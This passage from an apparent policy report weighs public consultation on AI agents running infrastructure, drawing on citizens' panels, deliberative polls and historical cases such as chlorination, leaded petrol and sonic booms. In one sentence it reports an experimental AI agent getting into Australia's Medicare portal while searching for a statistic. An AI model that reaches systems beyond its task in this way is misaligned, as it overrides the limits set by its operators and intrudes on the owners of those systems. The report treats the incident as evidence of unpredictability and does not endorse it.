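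Evidence from real proposals is mixed. Researchers examined 316 European Commission policy proposals from 2016 to 2021 and nearly 9,000 stakeholder comments. Proposals with at least one open public consultation received more support on average. Signs that the Commission had paid attention to the responses made no clear difference. Proposals with more transparent consultations received less support, perhaps because the Commission is most transparent about the proposals it expects people to dislike.

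Few experiments concern infrastructure. The Dutch psychologist Bart Terwel and colleagues reported three in 2010 on capturing carbon dioxide and storing it underground. The student participants were more willing to accept a decision if the decision-maker had first heard from interest groups, and if it had heard from opposing groups equally, mainly because they trusted such a decision-maker more. Similarly, in a survey of Americans living near wind turbines, people tended to call the planning process fair if they thought the community could influence the outcome. The developer's openness mattered even more. But people who like their local turbines may also remember the planning process more favorably.

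Consultation has much less effect on people who dislike the outcome, whose acceptance the operator most needs. The Swedish political scientist Peter Esaiasson and colleagues tested this in many experiments, some with invented decisions and some with real ones, and reported the results in 2019. Fair procedures made people somewhat more willing to accept a decision, but whether they liked the outcome mattered far more.

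A resident whose district comes first on the list for power cuts will probably still object after a hearing she considers fair. An operator that consults people only to avoid protests may therefore face them anyway. But if the resident is entitled to a say because the operator has power over her, as Kolodny's argument suggests, her remaining angry doesn't count against consulting her.

### How a citizens' panel works

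Survey participants respond to a short text within minutes, usually alone, while members of a citizens' panel have time to learn about a question and discuss it. An authority sets the question, and the organisers invite people at random. They often choose among those who accept so that the group resembles the population in characteristics such as age, sex and region. Members read briefings, question experts and talk in small groups with a moderator. They then draft recommendations and usually vote on them, and the authority decides what to do.

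The French Citizens' Convention on Climate of 2019 is one of the best-known citizens' panels, though it did not concern AI. According to Ter-Minassian, the organisers used a lottery to assemble 150 people who reflected French society on six characteristics, including education and type of location. The members received payment and compensation for lost earnings. They split into five groups, on subjects such as transport and housing, and met for seven sessions over several months. They produced 149 proposals for cutting greenhouse gas emissions.

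Their independence was harder to protect. Some members thought experts were steering the discussion, especially when the experts' advice conflicted with what members wanted. Activists lobbied them near the venue. The public also sent in more than 1,000 suggestions online, but members had too little time to consider them properly.

Random invitations don't produce a random panel, because most people decline. When Norwegian researchers invited 24,001 residents to discuss AI or another topic, 207 took part, fewer than one in a hundred. At that rate, the operator in the invented example would have to invite about 11,600 people to fill a panel of 100. Researchers on the same project found that people are more willing to come if organisers pay them more, invite people at random and don't make them reveal their opinions in public.

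### How Norwegians changed their minds about AI

*Knowledge and support for AI in the public sector* (Arnesen, Broderstad and colleagues, 2024) studied those 207 people to test whether learning about public-sector AI changes opinions. The study used a deliberative poll, in which people answer the same questions before and after a discussion. Such a poll has most of the features of a citizens' panel but doesn't end in a joint recommendation. A group of 118 discussed AI, and a comparison group of 89 discussed carbon capture and storage.

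According to Arnesen, in *Enhancing public sector AI*, participants received briefing material and then met online for five hours, with an automated moderator. Each small group chose questions for a panel of experts by majority vote. The study's supplement, *Knowledge and Support for Artificial Intelligence in the Public Sector* (2024), gives the average support for three uses of AI on a scale from 1 (oppose very strongly) to 7 (support very strongly).

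| Use of AI | AI group, before → after | Comparison group, before → after | Difference between the changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding where refugees settle | 4.28 → 5.22 | 4.19 → 4.26 | 0.88 |
| Choosing which people on sick leave to invite to a meeting about returning to work | 4.32 → 5.17 | 4.00 → 4.06 | 0.80 |
| Deciding which prisoners get parole | 3.58 → 4.49 | 3.49 → 3.42 | 0.97 |

These are large changes for five hours. Opinion on parole moved from slight opposition to slight support. The comparison group spent a similar day on another topic and barely changed its views, so enjoying a well-run event can't explain the result.

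Greater knowledge may not explain the rise in support either. The AI group's self-rated knowledge of AI rose by only about 0.4 points on a five-point scale, while its support rose by more than twice as much on a seven-point scale. Members might have responded to the experts' confidence, the choice of briefing material or each other. The experiment can't separate these causes, because everyone in the AI group was exposed to all of them. Participants also answered the final questions on the same day, and some may have returned to their old views a month later.

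Sixty-one per cent of the participants had higher education, compared with 37 per cent of everyone invited. The researchers reweighted the answers to match the population by age, gender and county, but not by education, and the results stayed essentially the same.

Other evidence suggests that learning about AI doesn't always increase support. *What do the public think about AI?* (Field Reid, Colom and Modhvadia, 2023), a review for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, includes a British survey in which graduates who felt more informed about technology were less likely to see benefits in facial recognition or in systems that assess eligibility. They had chosen what to read, and some of it was presumably about scandals. A briefing about Robodebt might have produced a different result in Norway.

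### What members asked for

Panels that write recommendations can state the conditions under which they would accept a system. In 2019 the Information Commissioner's Office (the British data protection regulator) and a patient-safety research centre held two citizens' juries of 18 people each. The jurors spent five days considering what to do when a more accurate AI system is harder to explain. They put accuracy first for diagnosing strokes and matching kidneys to patients, but valued explanations at least as much as accuracy for recruitment and criminal justice.

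The regulator had not promised to follow the juries, but it used their work in the guidance on explaining AI decisions that it published with the Alan Turing Institute in 2020. The guidance tells organisations to consider the context in which they use AI. A jury on the grid agent might similarly accept a system that nobody can fully explain if it prevents many more blackouts, but still want a reason when the same district loses power every time.

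In 2020, the Ada Lovelace Institute convened a Citizens' Biometrics Council of 50 members to consider technology that identifies people by their faces, voices or other characteristics. Members distinguished between uses of the same technology. Field Reid and colleagues quote one member who found it uncontroversial for withdrawing money from a bank but thought police surveillance in the street raised other issues. The council asked for comprehensive legislation, an independent oversight body and minimum standards. It met again in November 2022 to consider the Information Commissioner's planned guidance, which the regulator published in 2024. Guidance explains existing law, so it could not meet the council's request for new legislation.

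Nesta now runs panels of more than 100 people to judge particular AI tools for public services. Its *Five essential insights for public sector managers on AI and public trust* reports that 83 per cent of participants felt positive about social workers using a note-taking tool such as Magic Notes. Nesta has an interest in this method because it is promoting a "social readiness" label based on it. One advantage of the panels over general consultations on AI is that members can judge a real product and ask what it costs and who keeps the savings.

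People disagree about when to consult the public. In Nesta's accompanying poll, 27 per cent thought this should happen during testing and 28 per cent after a trial but before full use. After a trial there is more evidence, but a refusal may cost the operator more.

### Public input at AI companies

Developers have held consultations too. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for an AI model. Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast more than 38,000 votes, but they didn't meet to discuss the statements. About half of the resulting principles overlapped with Anthropic's own.

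Anthropic kept the final decision. Ovadya and colleagues report that it removed duplicates from the public's principles, changed some slightly and used them to train a research model. It later used one clause to train a model it released. Participants in such exercises may notice little difference between contributing to a rule and making one, but anyone who lost a vote or had a principle left out would have no procedure for challenging the company.

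Meta worked with Stanford University and the Behavioural Insights Team on a deliberative poll about generative AI. The poll could inform Meta's policies but not decide them. According to *Deliberation and AI Optimism*, by Arnesen, Tai and Serban, its participants were in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, and earlier deliberative polls had increased optimism about AI. Stanford researchers also helped run the Norwegian poll, so it and Meta's poll aren't entirely independent evidence of what deliberation does.

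Ovadya and colleagues, two of whom work at Meta, propose six "Democracy Levels" to describe how much power an authority has handed over. The examples below apply these levels to the grid agent.

| Level | Who decides | On the invented grid |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The authority alone | The operator installs the agent |
| 1 | The authority, after hearing the public | A panel advises, and the operator does what it likes with the advice |
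| 2 | The public, unless the authority amends or vetoes the decision by a process or criteria set beforehand | A panel writes the rule for ranking districts, which the operator can reject only on listed safety grounds |
| 3 | The public, with no veto if the decision is feasible and within its scope | The operator must apply the panel's rule |
| 4 | The same as level 3, and the process starts automatically | Any major update to the agent triggers a new panel |
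| 5 | Democratic bodies also decide when and how to hold such processes | Residents' institutions set the triggers and the procedure |

The exercises at Anthropic and Meta both reached level 1. Anthropic could have reached level 2 by announcing beforehand how it would edit, accept or reject the public's principles. Meta's Oversight Board operates at level 4 when it makes binding decisions on individual posts. Meta did not design the board to represent the public, so its decisions can bind the company without being especially democratic.

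Ovadya and colleagues see a stronger moral case for democratic decision-making when a decision affects third parties, those people can't reasonably opt out, and the effects justify the effort of asking them. They give AI systems that play a significant role in running "utility-scale infrastructure" as a plausible example, though they don't say which decisions must be democratic. They also warn against giving a panel more power over decisions if it is unrepresentative or badly informed, because the authority handing over that power may bind itself to a poor decision.

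Level 2 probably suits the grid best. It lets residents rank the districts, though they might unknowingly write a rule that overloads the remaining lines. A veto limited to safety would prevent this, provided the regulator, not the operator, judged whether the safety objection was genuine. The operator would also need the legal power to commit to following the panel, which it lacks if the law makes it solely responsible for emergency decisions.

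### Whether consultation can manufacture approval

An operator could copy the Norwegian poll to win support for its agent. If five hours of briefing and discussion can raise support by nearly a point, the operator might convene a panel, choose the experts and then announce that informed residents support the agent. It could steer the panel without lying, for example by asking how the agent should rank districts but never whether it should act alone, or by spending the morning on blackouts and ten minutes on mistaken power cuts.

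Even well-meaning organisers have a lot of control over a discussion. The Norwegian Board of Technology, a public advisory body, wrote three stories about hypothetical AI services for a workshop and provided the moderators for all five groups. This is a sensible way to run a small workshop, and the Board doesn't sell AI, but a grid operator that did the same would control most of what its panel heard.

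Field Reid and colleagues warn that using participation as a tick-box exercise threatens the legitimacy of decisions. Defenders of panels reply that organisers can guard against this. The operator can let an independent body choose the experts and publish the briefings, so that its critics can check them. It can also commit itself before the panel meets, when it doesn't yet know whether it will like the answer. Afterwards it can respond publicly to each recommendation and give reasons for any it rejects.

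The French convention shows that governments may not keep such commitments when nothing enforces them. The president, Emmanuel Macron, promised to submit the proposals "without a filter" to a referendum, a parliamentary vote or direct implementation. According to Ter-Minassian, the government didn't implement most of them in their original form, and the law it introduced in 2021 weakened several important ones. When the members met again that year, they gave the government an average score of 3.3 out of 10 for how it had used their work.

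The promise still had some value because it and the 149 proposals were public, so journalists and members could compare them with the law and show what had changed. If an operator collects advice privately and ignores it, nobody can make that comparison. Publishing a response may not make the operator more popular, as the European Commission's experience suggests, but it makes a misleading claim of public support easier to expose.

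A binding commitment gives the panel more power, because it can then stop a deployment. It is also a reasonable test of an operator's motives. If the operator says that residents' views are essential but won't agree to any condition under which it would leave the agent switched off, it probably wants approval for a decision it has already made.

### Real power cuts and the people outside the room

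Participants in these experiments read about decisions made by AI systems, but none of them lost electricity. Experiencing the effects of such a decision, such as being stuck in a lift, could change attitudes in either direction. Residents might be furious with an AI system that cut them off by mistake, or they might care only about when the power returns and not about what made the cut.

Researchers could learn something from power cuts that happen anyway, since they can't black out districts at random. After a power cut, an operator could send some customers a short notice and others a full explanation of how staff or software chose their district, then ask both groups whether they considered the decision legitimate. This would still measure only perceived legitimacy, but among people with something at stake.

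A panel is also small. If 60 of its 100 members support the agent, the margin of error is about ten percentage points either way, even if the members are a random sample. A panel will also probably miss small groups. If 3,000 of 2 million customers use ventilators, a random panel of 100 has only about a 14 per cent chance of including at least one of them. Reserving places for these groups would ensure they are included, but those members would speak for people who had not chosen them.

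The public may not want a panel to have the final decision. In the draft study *Deliberative Mini-Publics as Political Decision Mechanism*, 47.1 per cent of Norwegian respondents would give such a panel "some influence" over a political decision. Supporters of panels hope media coverage can spread the members' reasons to everyone else. That would help voters and legislators decide, and some residents might change their minds as the members did. Even so, the agreement of a hundred people would not be the consent of the other 1,999,900 customers, most of whom may never have heard that the panel met.

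## Technologies introduced without asking the public

AI agents are too new to have a long record on critical infrastructure, but companies and governments have often exposed whole populations to earlier technologies without asking them. Three American cases ended very differently. Chlorine in drinking water became normal, while leaded petrol harmed people for decades before regulators removed it. Sonic booms over Oklahoma City annoyed so many residents that the booms helped turn the country against supersonic airliners.

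### Chlorine in Jersey City's water

Jersey City got its water from a reservoir at Boonton, New Jersey, which a private company had built under an 1899 contract. The city was using about 40 million gallons a day, according to the court's opinion in *Mayor of Jersey City v. Flynn*. The contract promised pure and wholesome water, but sewage from towns upstream sometimes reached the reservoir, and the city sued. In May 1908 the court found that the water was unsafe at some times of the year. The company would have to pay for sewers in those towns unless it could find a substitute that worked as well.

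Its medical adviser, John Leal, doubted that sewers would be enough during big storms. He had been experimenting with chlorine, which is poisonous in large amounts. He reasoned that a dose well below one part per million would kill the bacteria without harming anyone who drank the water. He had some evidence for this, since the English city of Lincoln had treated its water with a similar chemical after a typhoid outbreak in 1905.

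Leal then went ahead "in almost complete secrecy", according to *How One Man Poisoned a City’s Water Supply*, without permission from the authorities or notice to the public. The court's timetable left no time for a pilot study. He and the engineer George Warren Fuller built a plant to add chlorine to the water supply, which began operating on 26 September 1908. Roughly a quarter of a million people were drinking the chlorinated water within days.

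Leal's employer stood to save a great deal of money because chlorine was much cheaper than sewers. The savings were a good reason for someone else to check his reasoning, though they didn't make it wrong. The court did so afterwards. Tata & Howard's *An Unlikely Connection to Safe Drinking Water* describes how the city kept fighting, arguing that the chemical treatment hadn't proved satisfactory and that the company should still build the sewers. Experts testified for both sides. In 1910 William Magie, the special master who heard the evidence for the court, found that chlorine made the water pure and wholesome.

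By then, Leal and Fuller had presented a detailed account to the country's water engineers, who could copy the method or criticise it. *History of Chlorination* (2018), a short account by the Association of State Drinking Water Administrators, mentions heavy opposition from Leal's peers at first. By 1918 more than 1,000 North American cities were chlorinating their water.

It is hard to say how many lives chlorination saved. Jersey City's typhoid rate was 40.6 per 100,000 before the city switched to the Boonton reservoir, and it had already fallen to 21.4 by 1906, before Leal acted. Across the United States, typhoid cases fell from about 100 per 100,000 people in 1900 to about 34 in 1920, but cities were also filtering water, building sewers and cleaning up their milk. The economists David Cutler and Grant Miller estimated in 2005 that clean water accounted for nearly half of the fall in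 big-city death rates in the early twentieth century. Mark Anderson and colleagues re-examined the question with data from 25 cities and found that neither filtration nor chlorination had contributed much to the fall in total or infant deaths. Chlorine does kill typhoid bacteria, so Leal was probably right about the water even if popular accounts exaggerate the number of lives he saved.

### Leaded petrol and the 1925 conference

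Researchers at General Motors discovered in 1921 that a little tetraethyl lead stops an engine from knocking, which let carmakers build more powerful engines. Filling stations began selling leaded petrol in February 1923. General Motors and Standard Oil set up the Ethyl Gasoline Corporation to market the additive. According to *Charles F. Kettering and the 1921 discovery of tetraethyl lead*, the chemical company du Pont gained both as the largest manufacturer of the additive and as the owner of a third of General Motors.

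Doctors had known for centuries that lead was poisonous. In October 1922, months before leaded gasoline was first sold, a chemistry professor warned the Public Health Service that the lead additive could be a serious menace. Two years later, five workers at a Standard Oil refinery in New Jersey died after going violently insane, and dozens more fell ill. A company spokesman advised reporters to say nothing about it, claiming that silence was in the public interest. Several cities and states temporarily banned the fuel.

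These deaths came from the concentrated additive, which refiners diluted about a thousandfold. Kettering, who ran research at General Motors, and others from the companies insisted that the diluted product was safe. Alice Hamilton of Harvard, a leading expert on lead poisoning, and the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson thought that spreading lead across the country would be a catastrophic mistake. Henderson (1925) wrote in February that New York's Public Health Council had virtually authorised sales to the public, and he urged the government to appoint a commission. By early May, The World, a New York newspaper, was reporting critics' complaints about possible influence over the original safety tests, which the federal Bureau of Mines had carried out with money from General Motors.

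Hugh Cumming, the US Surgeon General, held a conference on leaded petrol in Washington on 20 May 1925. The speakers included company executives, doctors, city and state health officials, and the scientists Alice Hamilton and Yandell Henderson. Grace Burnham of the Workers' Health Bureau and a trade-union official spoke for labour. Frank Howard of the Ethyl company called the lead additive a gift of God. This was a wider range of people than most infrastructure operators consult today, but nobody had chosen any of them to speak for the families who would breathe the exhaust, and the discussion lasted a single day.

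Ethyl suspended sales while a committee investigated. The U.S. Public Health Service's *Proceedings of a Conference* (1925) names the committee's seven members, led by the physiologist William Howell. The committee examined 252 men, including drivers and garage workers, and reported in January 1926 that it had found no good grounds for a ban. It also warned that wider use over many years might produce harm it hadn't been able to detect, and asked the government to continue the research. Congress never funded that research, and industry-funded scientists did most of the work on leaded petrol for the next four decades.

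The committee's warning was correct. Lead builds up in bones, and it damages children's brains at levels far too low to make a garage worker visibly ill. Between 1976 and 1980, the use of lead in American petrol fell by about half and average blood lead fell by 37 per cent. Michael McFarland and colleagues estimated in 2022 that childhood exposure to leaded petrol had lowered the IQ of Americans alive in 2015 by an average of 2.6 points. Their estimate combines several uncertain steps, but other research supports the conclusion that childhood lead exposure lowers IQ.

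*Ethyl lead gas history* says that scientific, legal and regulatory challenges to leaded petrol had no influence for fifty years, and accuses industry executives of falsely claiming that no alternative existed. The Environmental Protection Agency ordered the first reductions in 1973. By then, carmakers had their own reason to cooperate, because lead ruins the catalytic converters they needed to meet new pollution limits. The federal ban on leaded petrol for road vehicles took effect only in 1996, 73 years after the first sale. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021.

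### Six months of sonic booms

An aircraft flying faster than sound makes shock waves that reach the ground as a loud crack, or sonic boom. In the early 1960s the American government wanted to help build a supersonic airliner, but it already had reason to expect trouble from the boom. Aviation Week's *Check 6 Revisits* recounts that a government-funded study called the boom the chief problem in January 1961. About 150 supersonic flights over St Louis in 1961 and 1962 led to some 5,000 formal complaints and 1,624 damage claims, according to Gizmodo.

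The Federal Aviation Agency (now the Federal Aviation Administration, or FAA) decided to measure how much noise from sonic booms a city would tolerate. It picked Oklahoma City without asking the residents or their elected officials. Slate's *Boom and Bust* (2014) reports that a quarter of the city's jobs were in aircraft manufacturing, and that the local Chamber of Commerce held a dinner to celebrate. Residents registered 655 complaints in the first week.

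Military jets made 1,253 sonic booms over the Oklahoma City area between 3 February and 30 July 1964, usually eight a day. The booms came so regularly that some businesses scheduled breaks by them, according to a radio feature by Rachel Hopkin. A restraining order halted the flights on 13 May until a court overturned it. We Are The Mighty's *That time the Air Force bombarded Oklahoma City with sonic booms* says that political pressure ended the tests early, but they finished only a few days short of the six months officials had announced.

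NORC interviewed almost 3,000 adults three times during the sonic boom tests in Oklahoma City and told them it was a general survey about life in the area. *Community Reactions to Sonic Booms in the Oklahoma City Area* (Borsky, 1965) reports that 91 per cent thought at the first interview that they could learn to live with eight booms a day indefinitely. This fell to 81 per cent at the second interview and 73 per cent at the third. These figures include people who answered that they "might" accept the booms.

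Borsky left out the 29 per cent of residents who thought it improper to complain, because they might have hidden their annoyance. If all of them could have lived with the booms, the share of residents who could not would still be about 19 per cent, down from 27.

The booms got stronger as the figures fell, so the fall may not be due only to people losing patience. Typical pressure near the flight track rose from 1.13 pounds per square foot in the first period to 1.60 in the last. Borsky compared groups who had heard booms of about the same strength at different times: people near the track in the first period, further out in the second and furthest out in the third. The shares who were more than a little annoyed were almost identical, at 38, 37 and 36 per cent, so he attributed most of the rise in annoyance to stronger booms. That seems right, though a commentary printed with his report mentions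 that weaker booms during part of July brought no noticeable relief.

The FAA's complaint centre recorded about 12,400 contacts, but only about one in twelve seriously annoyed residents ever contacted it. Seventy per cent didn't know where to complain, and very few thought complaining would help. An operator that counts complaints could therefore badly underestimate how many people object. Residents also filed more than 4,500 damage claims. The worst damage engineers found in the test houses was slightly faster paint cracking, so many of these claims were probably mistaken, but the residents had no way to check that.

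The same commentary, co-written by the FAA official in charge of supersonic transport, raises but does not answer the question of how large a majority would have to find the booms acceptable before the government could judge them acceptable to the public. Borsky reported that among residents who thought the airliner essential, local booms unavoidable and damage unlikely, 92 per cent could accept the booms at the end, against 57 per cent of those who thought the opposite. He suggested that better public information could move people from the second group towards the first.

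### The ban and its possible repeal

The physicist William Shurcliff founded the Citizens League Against the Sonic Boom in 1967. Congress cut off funding for the American supersonic airliner in 1971, and two years later the FAA banned civil supersonic flight over American land (Popular Science, *Supersonic jets want a comeback. But can Americans stand the boom?*). Residents' complaints helped bring this about, though many members of Congress objected mainly to the cost. The FAA wrote in *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026) that it imposed the ban because researchers had been unable to identify an acceptable level of boom.

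The FAA proposes to replace its ban on supersonic flight over land with a limit of 0.11 pounds per square foot on pressure at the ground, about a tenth of the typical boom near the flight track in the first weeks of the Oklahoma City tests. President Trump had ordered the agency to repeal the ban by December 2025, according to National Law Review's *FAA Proposes New Framework for Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026). The House of Representatives passed a bill with a similar aim in March. The public could comment on the FAA's proposal until 17 August 2026, and the agency had not made the rule final by November.

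Aerospace America points out that the proposed rule limits pressure, not annoyance. NASA has built a quieter research aircraft, the X-59, and plans to fly it over selected communities and ask people what they think. AVweb's *NASA X-59 Begins Cross-Country Flight to Florida* (2026) describes those flights as still to come, so the government has proposed the rule before anyone has asked residents about the new aircraft. Most people may hardly notice the sound at a tenth of the old pressure, but officials in 1964 also thought they could predict what people would accept.

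### The three cases side by side

| | Chlorine | Leaded petrol | Sonic booms |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people knew beforehand | Small doses killed bacteria, and large ones were poisonous | Lead was a poison, but nobody had measured the effect of breathing a little for years | Booms annoyed people and led to damage claims |
| Who gained | The water company and most residents | The companies and drivers | Aircraft makers and future passengers |
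| Who bore the risk | The same residents | Refinery workers, then everyone near traffic, especially children | People under the flight track |
| Whether people could avoid it | Only by finding other water, if they knew | No | Only by staying out of the area |
| Whether anyone could reverse it | Yes, by turning off the feed | Only partly, because lead stays in soil and bones | Yes, by stopping the flights |
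| Who could stop it | The company or a court | The companies, cities and states | The FAA, a court or Congress |

Nobody asked the public in any of the three cases, so the lack of consent can't explain why they ended differently. The other rows are more useful for explaining the difference. The people Leal put at risk also stood to benefit, and he could have stopped adding chlorine the same day if they had started to fall ill. Leaded petrol gave drivers more engine power but exposed other people's children to lead, which had already harmed them by the time anyone could measure it.

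Independent checking also differed between the cases. In Jersey City, the party that distrusted chlorine had lawyers and witnesses, and a judge could rule against the company. The 1925 committee was independent too, but it had only months to look for a harm that takes years to appear, and no public body continued the work afterwards. In Oklahoma City, residents heard the booms eight times a day and could object without an expert's help.

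The grid agent in the invented example shares something with each of these technologies. Most residents gain from fewer blackouts, as most people did from cleaner water, but the riverside district may suffer more than its share of the agent's mistakes. Residents notice a power cut as easily as a boom, but they can't see why the agent chose their district, just as people couldn't see lead in the air.

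Leal's secrecy is the hardest part of the Jersey City case to defend. Asking every resident might have taken longer than the court allowed, but one newspaper notice would have informed them. Anyone who felt ill could then have mentioned the chlorine to a doctor, and the few who objected strongly could have looked for a well. Leal may have kept quiet because he feared that a frightened city would refuse the chlorine, and not just to save time.

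### How AI agents differ from chlorine, lead and booms

A developer can change an AI agent remotely after deployment, which should make mistakes easier to correct. If it finds a fault, it could restore the previous version on fifty grids in one night. By contrast, filling stations had to keep selling leaded petrol for years after regulators came to oppose it, partly because older cars were built to use it.

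A developer could install a faulty version of an AI system on fifty power grids in one night. Chlorination spread city by city over about ten years, and each waterworks had its own equipment, so a mistake in the dose would have affected one city while the others learned from it. A remote update removes that protection unless the developer releases it to one grid at a time.

Magie's finding also stayed relevant because chlorine had the same effect in 1918 as in 1908, but a court's approval of a grid agent might be out of date after the agent's next update.

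The larger difference is that an agent can act in ways nobody specified. Chlorine also had unexpected effects. In 1974 scientists reported that it reacts with natural matter in water to form compounds such as chloroform, some of which may cause cancer. Chemists could reproduce the reaction because it is consistent, and in 1979 the American government set a numerical limit on the compounds. The experimental agent got into Australia's Medicare portal after it had trouble finding a statistic. A slightly different task might never have led it there, so regulators can't limit such behaviour in the way they limited chloroform.

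A trial may also miss a rare failure. Suppose an agent would make a disastrous choice about once in 20 years of running one grid. A two-year trial would have a 1 − e^(−2/20), or about 10 per cent, chance of revealing this. Running the agent on fifty grids for two years gives 100 grid-years and raises the chance of seeing at least one disaster to 1 − e^(−100/20), or over 99 per cent, but it also puts the people served by all fifty grids at risk. The 1925 committee had a similar problem, since only wide use over many years could have revealed what it was looking for.

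Engineers can run an AI agent through a million simulated emergencies before it touches a real grid. Leal and Howell had no such option, because nobody could simulate the effects of growing up near traffic. Simulation should reveal many faults, but not those that depend on something it leaves out, such as an unexpected connection to another company's system.

### What three chosen cases can't settle

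This section includes these cases because they ended differently, so they don't show that a third of unapproved technologies turn out well. A writer could argue against asking the public by choosing chlorine, pasteurised milk and iodised salt, or for it by choosing leaded petrol, asbestos and Robodebt. Both lists would be accurate, but neither would help predict what happens with an AI agent.

A fair sample would require a list of every technology that companies or governments introduced without asking the public, including those that worked uneventfully and those that were quietly dropped, and nobody has one. Historians write about the cases that reached the courts or Congress, or that put people in hospital. It is also unclear what counts as one technology, since a waterworks changes its pumps, pipes and chemicals many times in a century.

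History also can't show how people would have answered if they had been asked. Informed residents of Jersey City might have welcomed chlorine in 1908, or they might have paid for filters instead to keep a poison out of their water. Voters in many American towns decided on fluoride half a century later, but their votes are a poor guide because fluoride was meant to protect teeth, not to stop a deadly disease.

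A public vote in 1926 might well have approved leaded petrol. Drivers wanted the power, and an official committee had just found no grounds for a ban. Some voters would have listened to Hamilton and Henderson's warnings, but the best evidence that they were right came decades later. The public most needed continued independent monitoring, and a vote might have secured this if it had made monitoring a condition of approval.

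The Oklahoma City figures come closest to an answer, because those residents had at least heard the booms. The 73 per cent who said they could learn to live with the booms would have won a vote easily if they had voted the same way. But NORC did not ask residents whether they agreed to the booms, and almost all of them knew by the last interview that the flights would stop after July.

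## Technologies on which the public was asked

Unlike the residents of Oklahoma City, some communities have had a formal say over a new technology. The decisions in the table differ in who answered, how far the project had progressed, and whether the answer was binding. Like the cases of chlorine, lead and sonic booms, they were hand-picked, so they can't show how often asking the public works. But each one tests a procedure that somebody might propose for an AI agent on the grid.

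| Case | Who answered | Stage | Force of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gene research in Cambridge, Massachusetts, 1976 | A board of residents picked by the city manager | While Harvard was planning a laboratory | Advice, which the council made law |
| Zwentendorf nuclear plant, Austria, 1978 | All Austrian voters | After construction | Binding |
| Nuclear waste at Olkiluoto, Finland, 2000 | The municipal council | Before construction | A veto |
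| Nuclear waste at Yucca Mountain, Nevada, 2002 | The state's governor | After years of study, before construction | A veto that Congress could override |
| Dutch smart meters, 2009 | The Senate, and later each household | Before the national roll-out | Binding |
| Modified mosquitoes in the Florida Keys, 2016 | One neighbourhood and the whole county, separately | Before a field trial | Advice |

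### The right to refuse a Dutch smart meter

A smart meter records a home's energy use at short intervals and sends the readings to the company that runs the network. In January 2008 the Dutch government asked parliament to put one in every home. *Smart metering and privacy in Europe* (Cuijpers and Koops, 2012) describes a plan for hourly gas readings and quarter-hourly electricity readings. The network company could also have cut off a home remotely, for instance during a disaster or if the customer didn't pay. Anyone who refused the meter would have risked a fine of up to 17,000 euros or six months in prison. This case is the closest one here to the invented example, because the plan would have given an operator digital control over the supply to people's homes.

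Quarter-hourly meter readings show when people are out and when they are probably asleep. More frequent readings can reveal which appliances are running, and sometimes even what is on television. *Dutch Senate blocks mandatory meters* (van Staden ten Brink, 2009) reported that senators worried hackers could intercept the data.

The Dutch data protection authority initially objected to the bill, partly because it did not require consent. The minister then agreed that energy suppliers would need a customer's explicit consent to get the most detailed readings, though they would still receive daily ones. This satisfied the authority, and the lower house passed the bill in July 2008.

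The Dutch consumers' association was not satisfied with the plan and commissioned Cuijpers and Koops to test it against Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life and the home. Article 8 requires a government to show that any interference with privacy is necessary in a democratic society. Cuijpers and Koops concluded that the Dutch government had not shown this for the detailed readings or for making the meters compulsory. A display inside the home, for example, might help people save energy without any readings leaving the house. They added that the remote switch would give hackers a new opportunity, and that the government had produced little evidence of the fraud it was meant to prevent.

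On 7 April 2009 the Dutch Senate refused to accept the bills unless the minister changed them. Provincial councillors elect the Senate, so householders had only an indirect say at this point. The main account of the episode comes from two people whose report helped to stop the plan. Privacy may not have been the only reason it was stopped.

The economic case was weak too. In a document from the Dutch Senate (Eerste Kamer), senators noted that the minister herself no longer considered the expected fall in prices or the 2 per cent energy saving certain. In *Energie-efficiëntie* (2009), the record of a Senate debate that March, one speaker put the benefits at between 0.1 and 2 billion euros over 50 years, although a meter lasts only about 15. A plan with larger and more certain benefits might have passed with the same privacy flaws. The minister had also reportedly told senators that BEUC, the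 umbrella group for European consumer organisations, favoured compulsory meters, but BEUC wrote to her that it had not yet settled its position.

Under the revised law, which the Senate accepted in February 2011, a household could keep its old meter without penalty, take a smart meter and have the company stop reading it, accept standard readings about every two months, or consent to more detailed readings and withdraw that consent at any time. In Privacy First's *Opt-in, now that's clever!*, the computer scientist Jaap-Henk Hoepman objected that people should have to opt in to the meter rather than opt out, because otherwise a household that never replies ends up with one.

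Large-scale installation began in 2015, and by the early 2020s more than four in five Dutch homes had a smart meter. Evidently, households didn't need to be threatened with prison to accept one. But the meter was the default and households didn't pay extra to have it installed, so the high uptake is clearer evidence of acceptance than of informed consent.

A grid operator could use the same approach for the part of its AI system that monitors electricity use in homes, by letting each household decide whether the system may use its detailed meter readings. One household's refusal wouldn't cut off its neighbours' power.

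### A board of residents reviews gene research

Recombinant DNA research joins genes from different organisms. In February 1975 about 140 people, nearly all of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California to decide how to resume experiments that many researchers had paused because of possible dangers. They matched the strictness of laboratory precautions to each experiment's estimated risk. The National Institutes of Health built on this approach in federal guidelines released on 23 June 1976.

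The public had almost no part in the Asilomar meeting. An article in The Conversation suggests that wider participation would have put cost and access on the agenda, and might have prevented the high price of recent gene treatments for sickle cell disease. The claim about the agenda is plausible, but the one about prices is hard to believe because they depend on decades of later decisions about patents, research and insurance.

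Harvard was planning a laboratory for this research in Cambridge, and the city council held a hearing on it the day the guidelines came out. Two weeks later the council voted five to four for a three-month moratorium on the riskier experiments, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*. It later extended the moratorium by another three months, and it also asked the city manager to set up a review board.

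Many people told the manager to appoint supporters, opponents and some neutral citizens. He rejected this in his letter to the council (City of Cambridge, 1976) because he thought it would create antagonism. The members he chose included a nun who worked as a nurse, a clerk at a typewriter-ribbon company, a scholar of urban development and a physician. Cambridge Day counts seven members and says none had experience of biology research. The manager's letter lists nine, including a doctor certified in infectious diseases, so the board had some medical knowledge.

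The board's members met twice a week for four months, more than 30 times in all, and heard arguments from both sides as a jury would. The Norwegians who changed their minds about public-sector AI had five hours. The board's task was also narrower than the public argument, which included whether people should alter genes at all. Its members had to judge only whether research under the second-highest of four levels of containment might harm public health in Cambridge.

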